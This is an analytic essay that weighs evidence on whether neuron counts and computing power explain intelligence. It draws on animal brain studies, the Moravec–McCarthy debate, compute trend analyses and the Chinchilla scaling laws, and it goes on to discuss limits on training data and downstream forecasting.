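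Some measures of ability do increase with brain size. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues reported results from 36 species on two tests of self-control. In one test, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. It then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. Species with larger brains did better on average, and brain size relative to body size was a poorer predictor. But closely related species tend to have similar brains and behaviour, so the 36 species provide far fewer than 36 independent data points. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues call the number of neurons in the cortex or its equivalent the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive ability found so far.

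### Which neurons count?

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person but isn't more intelligent. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex has only a third as many neurons as ours, and slightly fewer than a chimpanzee's. The researchers took this as support for the idea that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

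But they had previously proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to ability. The elephant contradicts that proposal, so they dropped the cerebellum from the count. They speculated that the extra neurons in the elephant's cerebellum control its trunk, but acknowledged that the cerebellum also exchanges signals with the entire cortex and contributes to thinking. The revised proposal may be right, but the elephant can't be used to test it because the proposal was revised to fit the elephant.

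The change also affects comparisons between machines and people. About 69 billion of our 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, so anyone who uses the total as a target for AI is mostly counting cells that the cortical theory leaves out. People can manage surprisingly well without a cerebellum. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without one, who walked unsteadily and slurred her speech but was married and had a daughter. The cerebellum distorts comparisons based on synapses less, because most of its neurons receive only about four inputs each.

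Whales could be a more serious counterexample. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology to estimate that ten long-finned pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice the human figure from the same method. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why humans are cleverer than whales. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dispute such counts. They found a quarter as many cortical neurons in a minke whale as an older stereological study had reported, and the pattern in hoofed mammals, the whales' closest relatives, implies only about 3 billion for a pilot whale.

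They blame the older counts on undersampling. The earlier minke study had counted at most 215 neurons per brain, in 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000, and Mortensen and colleagues counted about 198 per whale. However, a random sample of 198 has an expected error of only about 7%, so chance could not have made the average for ten whales twelve times too high. If the high figure is wrong, something other than sample size must have biased it. The low figure is also open to doubt, because it comes from a single brain and from a laboratory whose theory the high one would undermine. But it fits the neuron densities of other mammals much better, which makes it the more plausible of the two. Counting the same whale's brain with both methods would settle the matter.

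Even the high count might not mean that whales have more processing power. Mortensen and colleagues note that a cortical layer found in land mammals is missing or barely developed in whales, and that the frontal region is small or absent. Minke whale neurons also have fewer places to receive signals than a giraffe's, and they may spend much of their energy on producing heat. If a whale's neuron does less than a human's, neuron counts don't measure computing power, and the same doubt applies to comparisons between neurons and units in a machine.

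### Crows and bees

Brain weight is a poor guide to ability across species. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's around 400, yet when Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave ravens the transparent-tube test in 2016, the ravens did as well as great apes. The gap in neuron count is smaller, because birds pack their neurons very densely. A raven has almost five times as many neurons in its pallium as a cat has in its cortex, but only about a fifth as many as a chimpanzee, so the chimpanzee's additional neurons gave it no advantage on this task.

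Honeybees have about a million neurons, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that abstract thought needs a large brain. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees in a Y-shaped maze. Each bee saw a colour at the entrance and found sugar water if it then chose the arm with the same colour. The bees had learned a relation between two things, since they could also match striped patterns that they had not seen in training, and bees trained on smells could match colours. Other bees learned to choose the arm that did not match.

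Passing the test does not make a bee as intelligent as a monkey that passes a similar one. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues showed that a simple simulated network modelled on the bee's brain can learn the task, because its neurons respond less strongly to something they have just encountered. A task that seems to require abstract thought can be solved with little computation. The size of the animals that usually perform a task is therefore a poor guide to the size of machine needed for it.

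### Brain size and test scores among people

People's brains share the same basic structure, so comparing people avoids some of these problems. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Differences in volume thus account for about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about 3.6 IQ points higher.

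A defender of the size argument can fairly say that human brains differ too little in size to show a large effect. But the correlation doesn't prove that extra volume causes higher scores, because good nutrition, for example, could increase both. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, without a matching difference in average scores. Within a species, volume is also a poor measure of how many neurons a brain has. Among the five women whose counts Goriely reports, the lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion.

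### Why species comparisons cannot isolate size

An engineer can enlarge a network without changing anything else, but when a species evolves more neurons, other traits usually change too. Herculano-Houzel reported in 2019 that species with more cortical neurons also tend to mature later and live longer. They have more time to learn, so their greater ability could come partly from experience.

An animal's body also affects its test results. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes elephants as worse than chimpanzees at using tools. But an elephant has to hold a stick with its trunk, which it also needs for smelling and feeling its way to food. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues reported that a young elephant named Kandula never used sticks to get fruit that was out of reach. When they gave him a large box, he pushed it under the fruit and stood on it.

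Culture makes the comparison between humans and other apes especially difficult. People have had brains of about today's size for at least 100,000 years, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. Growth in brain size therefore doesn't explain the mathematics and science developed since then. Much of what a modern adult can do depends on knowledge that earlier generations accumulated, and chimpanzees inherit very little such knowledge.

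Defenders of the size argument can reply that animals within one lineage have similar brain architecture, so comparisons among primates come closer to changing size alone. The best evidence for this reply comes from guppies. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that two generations of selective breeding had produced lines whose brains differed in size by about 9%. Females from the large-brained lines were better at learning to tell two symbols from four, though males were not. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* later found that the number of neurons had changed in step with brain size.

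This is much closer to a controlled experiment than any comparison between wild species, and it supports the view that enlarging a working brain can improve it. The primate counts make it plausible that the same thing happened, over a much larger range, in the evolution of humans. But the reply doesn't help with Sutskever's example, because nobody knows what an ant's brain could do if it had as many neurons as a cat's. The lineages of ants and cats separated more than 500 million years ago, and their brains have very different designs.

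## Hardware and breakthroughs in the history of AI

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that slow computers may have caused all of AI's past failures. Moravec had argued much the same since 1976, and in 1998 he supported the argument with a history of the machines that AI researchers used.

### Moravec's thirty-year stall

Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Moravec estimates that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Computing became cheaper, but the money available for each AI computer fell just as fast. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, gives typical prices, and his article of the same period names some of the machines:

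| Period | Typical computer for AI research | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | The supercomputers of the time | $10 million |
| 1970s | Large shared machines such as the PDP-10 | $1 million |
| Early 1980s | Minicomputers such as the VAX | $100,000 |
| Late 1980s | Workstations such as the Sun-3 | $10,000 |
| 1990 | A low-end personal computer | $1,000 |

All of these ran at roughly 1 MIPS. By 1990 no cheaper computer was worth buying, so falling prices began to give researchers more speed instead. Their programs ran at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years computers began to read printed text and transcribe speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, and a 1-MIPS machine would have needed almost five years.

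Computer chess was the main exception to the stall. Winning programs brought so much publicity that IBM, Cray and other companies lent their best machines. Chess programs played at beginner level in the 1950s, and Deep Blue defeated Kasparov in 1997. Moravec credits this improvement partly to a handful of good ideas, but mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

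The contrast between chess and the rest of AI suggests that hardware mattered, but the two also differed in other ways. Chess has exact rules and a clear result, so programmers could test any idea by playing games. Researchers also produced many of the field's most important ideas during the stall, including statistical speech recognition in the 1970s and the first convolutional networks, which later transformed image recognition, in the 1980s. This fits Moravec's view that old ideas needed faster machines to succeed. But researchers in 1960 lacked more than hardware, because they did not have these ideas yet.

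Hardware did not always help. From 1982 to 1992 Japan's government spent about $400 million on the Fifth Generation project, which built computers with hundreds of processors to run AI programs based on formal logic. The machines worked, but the project never achieved the conversation and translation abilities its planners had hoped for.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was Moravec's adviser at Stanford. Moravec recalls that McCarthy considered existing computers sufficient and joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In 1976 Moravec complained that researchers who held this view treated AI like theoretical physics, as if building intelligent machines would be trivial once someone found the laws of intelligence.

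McCarthy (1976) replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also thought that existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. He rejected as "simply false" Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known.

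McCarthy then argued against Moravec using Moravec's own figures. Moravec had estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole image of a million points. His laboratory's PDP-10 took 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow for real-time vision. But people take in about ten images per second, so the PDP-10 could process a single image in 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed was all he lacked, he should have been able to demonstrate a program that interpreted one picture correctly but very slowly.

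This is a good argument against the sufficiency claim, because Moravec had no such program. It is weaker against the research-bottleneck claim, because testing one version of a vision program on a hundred pictures would have taken half a year, and few researchers could have improved a program at that pace. McCarthy partly accepted this point. He wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in power, though he doubted that it was necessary or sufficient.

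### Would pooling the computers have helped?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whose computers were supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the best machine available to any AI researcher, the speed of typical workstations did not matter, and Moravec needed to show that no researcher had access to anything faster.

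Moravec replied that most supercomputers went to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers, and that AI's entire budget over several decades would not have paid for a serious one. A few AI laboratories did have a Connection Machine, which divided its work among thousands of small processors. Moravec tried one with 4,096 processors in 1992, but the processors spent so much time communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop computer.

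Moravec calculated that concentrating all the equipment at 1% of AI sites would have given each 100 times the power, a gain equivalent to about seven years of falling prices. But he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic even this would speed up progress, because a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers still leaves each with ten times as much.

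Moravec then made a simple model. He assumed that human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, that a standard computer starts at 100 MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. The total budget for computers stays the same in each case:

| Researchers | Power of each computer, relative to the standard one | Year in which the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
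| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | About 100 | 14 |

Even the most extreme redistribution saves only six years, and the ten remaining researchers would have to make all the discoveries that 1,000 people would otherwise have made in twenty years. Moravec didn't think they could, because progress takes a lot of trial and error and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He still considered computing power the pacing factor under the conditions of 1998, but his answer implies that there is a limit to how many researchers more computing power can replace.

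Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how fast a given number of researchers with given machines would make discoveries. Without one, it could not show how best to divide the money. For instance, if large numbers of researchers could work together without slowing each other down, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware was cheap enough, then hire millions of people.

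He also questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and handwriting recognition because they expected processor speed to limit progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. If they were right, Moravec's examples would show a closer link between hardware and progress than AI as a whole does. Moravec answered that these researchers had underestimated how much computation human intuition takes. Language models have since provided some support for his view, because they acquire knowledge by processing enormous amounts of text. But most of that text was not available in digital form in 1976, so faster computers alone could not have supplied the knowledge.

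### Measuring the link in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how closely performance followed hardware in five fields. One was oil exploration, which Moravec had named as another likely exception to the stall. They fitted a straight line for each field:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

The logarithm rises by one when compute grows tenfold, so b is the gain in performance that goes with ten times the compute. The share explained, or R², is the fraction of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

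| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain with ten times the compute | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | Error in US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | 0.30 to 0.36 °F less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
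| Oil exploration | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

A player with an Elo rating 242 points above an opponent's is expected to win about 80% of the available game points. In protein folding, a program must predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks.

Because performance rises with the logarithm of compute, steady gains require exponential growth in compute. Chess programs used an average of 38% more compute each year. The formula predicts that this would add about 34 Elo points a year, close to the 37.6 they gained. If programmers had instead added a fixed amount of compute each year, equal to what they started with, the first 242 points would have taken 9 years, the next 242 another 90 years, and the 242 after that another 900 years.

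Looking a few moves further ahead in chess takes much more computation. If each player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means evaluating a million. Similarly, weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height makes eight times as many blocks.

As Thompson and colleagues acknowledge, the shares explained by compute reflect both hardware and "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". In 2006, for example, Go programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from the resulting position. The method improved the programs and also made extra processors more useful, so one team moved its program to supercomputers in 2008. The fitted line attributes to compute any improvement that coincides with its growth, including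 the part that came from the new method.

Another problem is that long upward trends make it hard to isolate the effect of hardware. As computers became faster over the decades, programming tools and programmers' understanding of chess also improved, and any of these would correlate with ratings. Thompson and colleagues therefore also tested whether changes in compute from one observation to the next went with changes in performance. Changes in compute explained only 3% of the variation in chess, 18% in oil exploration and 24% in Go. They explained 95% in protein folding, but with only four data points. In weather forecasting, the relationship was statistically significant only for forecasts three days ahead. The researchers note that this is a demanding test, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

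The oil result is the least convincing. The same analysis implies that with unchanged computers, BP's success rate would fall by 14 percentage points a year because the easy sites run out. At that rate, a company that started with no failures would find nothing after about seven years. The slope is therefore implausible if taken literally, though the line may describe BP's record.

Thompson and colleagues base their case for causation mainly on experiments by engineers. Weather forecasters, for instance, let a calculation run for two hours instead of one to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. Thompson and colleagues also argue that the owners of these systems would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware that did not help. Both arguments show that more compute improves results, but not that it accounts for half or nine tenths of past improvement.

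An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that compute can have a much smaller effect than the fitted line implies. A protein-folding group varied the compute and kept its method the same. For the hardest proteins, the kind in the main analysis, the results table shows a gain of about 0.3 points from ten times the compute. (The accompanying text puts the gain at 3%.) Across different programs, ten times the compute was associated with a gain of 6.7 points. Much of that difference probably came from better methods, such as those in DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which supplied two of the five data points.

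### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from AI's history that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and by a large margin. A research project usually ends before computers have become much faster, so building in expert knowledge is the quickest way to get results. Over decades computers improve enormously, but programs full of expert knowledge tend to be too complicated to benefit from the faster machines.

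Sutton gives four examples:

- Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess.
- Go followed about 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play.
- In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.
- In computer vision, neural networks replaced features that researchers had designed by hand.

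Sutton concludes that researchers should build into AI systems only methods for discovering knowledge, and that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. His conclusion supports a long-run version of the main-driver claim, but it gives less support to the sufficiency claim, because somebody has to invent methods that can use the hardware. He writes that statistical speech recognition won after computation became plentiful and researchers found a way to use it well.

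The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He acknowledged Sutton's many good examples but rejected the conclusion. He argued that we should compare the total cost of each solution, and that all solutions so far have required a lot of human ingenuity. In his view, machine learning only changes where people have to apply that ingenuity.

Convolutional networks illustrate his point. An object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, so the designers made the network apply the same small set of connections at every position. This use of human knowledge about images greatly reduces what the network has to learn. Sutton also mentions convolution, but as one of the few assumptions that modern vision systems still contain.

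Sutton and Brooks disagree partly about what to count. Sutton compares rival methods after decades of progress in hardware, while Brooks counts the human work behind the winning method. They could both be right if ingenuity remains essential but is most useful in methods that improve with more compute. Sutton also discusses only contests won by methods that relied on computation. To judge how reliable his lesson is, we would also need to know how often general methods failed despite having plenty of compute.

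### Image recognition in 2012

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network later known as AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Programs had five guesses to identify which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Hardware clearly mattered. The team trained the network for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, each card was about a million times as fast as a PDP-10, which is the increase Moravec had asked for in 1976. Training took around 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would have taken a 1-MIPS computer almost 16,000 years.

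The graphics cards that trained AlexNet were ordinary gaming hardware that cost about $500 each, and faster machines had existed for years. By Moravec's figures, the best supercomputers of 1998 performed 10¹² calculations per second, so one of them could in principle have trained AlexNet in about six days, but nobody tried. Such a machine cost tens of millions of dollars, and few people would have lent it to neural network researchers. This supports one version of Moravec's argument, that AI progress depends on the hardware an ordinary research group can afford.

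The data did not exist in 1998 either. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009 after paying thousands of online workers to check the labels. Caltech 101, a popular collection in the 2000s, had about 9,000 pictures. A network with AlexNet's 60 million parameters could simply have memorised so few examples.

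The Toronto team also needed better methods. Convolutional networks trained by gradient descent dated from the 1980s, but the team used a simpler type of artificial neuron that learned several times faster. They also switched off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, a technique called dropout. Without it, the network fitted its training pictures too closely and did worse on new ones.

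The researchers expected better results from faster chips and larger datasets, and this prediction proved correct over the next few years. But hardware, data and method had all become available within a few years of each other, so the timing of the breakthrough cannot show that any one of them was decisive.

### OpenAI's count of training compute

OpenAI's widely cited *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, starting with AlexNet. By the time of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely through self-play, this compute had grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

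The accompanying chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. This selection can show how fast the largest projects grew, but not whether compute caused their success, because it leaves out failures that used a lot of compute and successes that used little. OpenAI named algorithms and data as the other two sources of progress but found them hard to track.

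Some readers doubted that such growth could last. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) examined how long developers could afford it. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, explains that most of the increase came from higher spending, not better chips, and that even companies the size of Google could not continue for much more than two and a half years. Growth did slow. Researchers who repeated the count for 2012 to 2022 found a doubling time of 5.7 months, or roughly fourfold growth per year instead of almost twelvefold. If OpenAI's original trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 30,000 times as much compute as Grok 4.

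The same forum post describes an argument by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. People who followed AI in 2018 already knew how much it had improved, so learning that this had taken 300,000 times more compute should make them less optimistic about what further increases would achieve. A post on AI Impacts makes a similar argument by comparing AI with the drug industry, where research spending has grown exponentially but the rate of new discoveries has not. Rapid growth in compute can thus be a sign that each advance requires more of it.

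### From association to cause

Progress can also lead to more hardware. OpenAI's founders started looking for much more capital after their program won at Dota 2, and the Go programmers moved to supercomputers after they had found a better algorithm. In such cases, good results attract money for larger computers, and the next good results appear on those machines. A chart of performance against compute looks much the same whether the progress or the hardware came first.

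Even a complete record of a breakthrough's causes would not let us assign each one a definite share of the result. AlexNet's methods would have achieved little on two graphics cards without ImageNet, and little with ImageNet on a 1-MIPS computer. When each ingredient multiplies the value of the others, no definite share of the result comes from hardware, just as no definite share of a field's area comes from its length.

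History is better evidence of what past computers could not do than of how much compute a task needs. The 16,000-year calculation shows that researchers in 1980 could not have trained AlexNet on their own computers. It does not show that image recognition needs that much compute, because a better method might need less. In chess, programmers later found such methods. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994. Such a computer ran at about 70 MIPS, roughly 1/40,000 of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue.

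That seems to support McCarthy, who thought existing machines needed only better programs. A computer from 1994 may be able to run Stockfish, one of the strongest modern programs, but programmers who had only such computers would have found it much harder to develop the program. Stockfish's developers test each small change by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games.

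## Training experiments: what more compute buys

Experiments can separate the effects of hardware and methods, which improved together in the history of AI. Researchers train many networks with the same design, kind of data and training algorithm, and vary only the size of the network and the amount of data. Then they fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results and use it to predict how well larger networks will perform.

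For language models, these experiments usually measure the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A model that was certain and right would have a loss of 0. An average loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%.

### Kaplan's power laws and the Chinchilla correction

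Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They used 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as there was enough data and compute. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%, a trend that held over eight orders of magnitude. The arrangement of the parameters hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

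These results encouraged laboratories to build bigger models. According to the formulas, a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and MT-NLG, a model by Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly as much text as Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that such models were far too large for their data. They traced part of the error to how the earlier experiments scheduled training. Training programs change the parameters in large steps at first and smaller ones towards the end, and the loss drops further as the steps shrink. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and estimated the results of shorter training from readings taken midway, when the steps were still large. They therefore overestimated the loss that shorter training could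 reach. Most of the models Kaplan's team trained were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

Hoffmann's team estimated the best division of compute in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time. They also set nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. Very small models learned too little from the text and very large ones saw too little of it, so each budget had a best size in between. Finally, they fitted a formula to all their runs:

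L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the model's loss.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The estimate was 1.69.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size. The estimates were A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from limited training text. The estimates were B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

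The last two terms together are the reducible loss. Applied to DeepMind's two models, which used almost the same compute, the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total, with E | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was already so large that its limited size added little to its loss. More than four fifths of its reducible loss, the part that a larger model or more training text could remove, came from too little text. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss by 0.03, but its additional training text lowered it by 0.09.

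### What ten times the compute buys

Training compute is about 6ND, so a tenfold budget lets the product of N and D grow tenfold. With these exponents, the best way to spend it is on 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens:

- The size term shrinks by a factor of 2.8^0.34 ≈ 1.42.
- The text term shrinks by a factor of 3.5^0.28 ≈ 1.42.

The reducible loss therefore falls to 1/1.42 of its old value, a reduction of about 30%. If developers always choose the best division, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.154), where 0.154 is ab/(a + b). Halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute, and halving it twice takes about 8,000 times as much. The total loss changes less because E stays the same. For a model like Chinchilla, ten times the compute would lower the total loss by 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86.

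These numbers depend heavily on the exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from one of Hoffmann's charts, using the colour of each dot to work out the model's loss. The published formula fitted these results badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the text term by about 13%. The formula also recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's other two methods agreed with the 20 that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

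The corrected values are E = 1.82, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which also imply about 20 tokens per parameter. With them, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 34%, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute. The first set of exponents gave 90 times, an overestimate of more than 80%, although both sets came from the same models and results.

Extrapolation also depends on the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the Chinchilla formula and compares the two on models far outside the fitted range. In one test the new formula's error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, and in another the two did almost equally well. Scaling laws summarise measurements, and no theory guarantees that they hold beyond the range tested, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating them as local models of that range.

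### Why a synapse count is the wrong target

Gopher would rank above Chinchilla if progress were measured by comparing parameters with synapses, although Chinchilla was the better model. Google's Switch Transformer of 2021, with 1.7 trillion parameters, was even closer to the brain by that measure. It could be that large because it used only a small part of its network for each token.

A target for size therefore means little without a target for data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,400 times the training compute of Grok 4. A developer with less compute than that would get a lower loss from a smaller network. Defenders of the brain comparison can fall back on a target in FLOP, which Chinchilla's success does not affect, but then they can no longer use the number of synapses to decide how large to make the model.

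Developers have since moved even further from the brain's proportions. The smallest version of Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its training used slightly more compute than Chinchilla's, and according to the formula, a larger model would have performed better with the same compute. But the small model costs about a ninth as much to run as Chinchilla, which matters more to a company with many users.

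### The supply of text

If training data must grow with model size, text could run out before money or chips do. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. This figure allows for low-quality text and for training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The researchers expected models to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends at the time continued.

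A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, almost seven times this stock. At Chinchilla's ratio, the whole stock is enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, about 54 times the compute used for Grok 4. If training compute grows fourfold per year, as it did from 2012 to 2022, the largest runs will reach that level in 2028.

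People write new text too slowly to keep up with the growth in training data. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (2024), Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla said that data on the internet grows by about 7% per year and training data by 200%. At 7%, the amount of data on the internet takes about ten years to double. Some languages have much less text than others. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026). Chinese laboratories can also train on English text, but it contains less about Chinese law, history or everyday life.

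Training on the same text repeatedly helps only up to a point. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which up to four passes were almost as useful as new text, while later passes quickly lost value. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With too many passes, the models began to memorise the text and their loss on new text rose. Making the network ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Once the data had run out, using more compute in these ways helped little or did harm.

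Researchers got much more from the same text by penalising large parameter values, which discourages memorisation, and by averaging the predictions of several models. Both techniques use extra compute to make up for missing data. But *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best possible result can require an impractical number of training steps, which must run one after another even if more chips are available. These experiments used at most 3 billion tokens and 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

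Villalobos and colleagues also consider AI-generated text and learning from other kinds of data. Generated text works best where a program can check it, as in mathematics and programming. In those fields, compute can partly replace human writing.

### From lower loss to useful ability

Loss is an indirect measure of how useful a language model is, because it averages over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. The formula's predicted losses correspond to a probability of 13.6% for the typical next token with Gopher and 14.4% with Chinchilla. But on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, though Chinchilla did slightly worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

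When a task has many steps, steady improvement on each step can produce a sudden improvement in the final score. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves 11% of such problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Someone who saw only the final scores of small models might conclude that the models were learning nothing.

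Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, nevertheless predicted test scores well. The team, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and skipped the loss altogether. They fitted a formula that goes directly from compute to accuracy:

−ln Q = K/Cᵏ

Q is the accuracy, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and K and k are constants for each test. They fitted the equation to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on mathematical word problems.

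The study shows that a laboratory can forecast the accuracy of its next, somewhat larger model if it keeps the recipe the same. It does not show that enough compute will solve every task, because the researchers assumed in their formula that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method cannot predict when a model will begin to learn a task it still fails. Grok 4's training used more than 10,000 times the compute of their largest run. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts became unreliable when the target model used more than about 100 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

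Forecasts were much less successful in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance followed a simple function of the loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically, showed no trend or became worse as the loss improved. Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in another, which gave the models a different number of answers to choose from.

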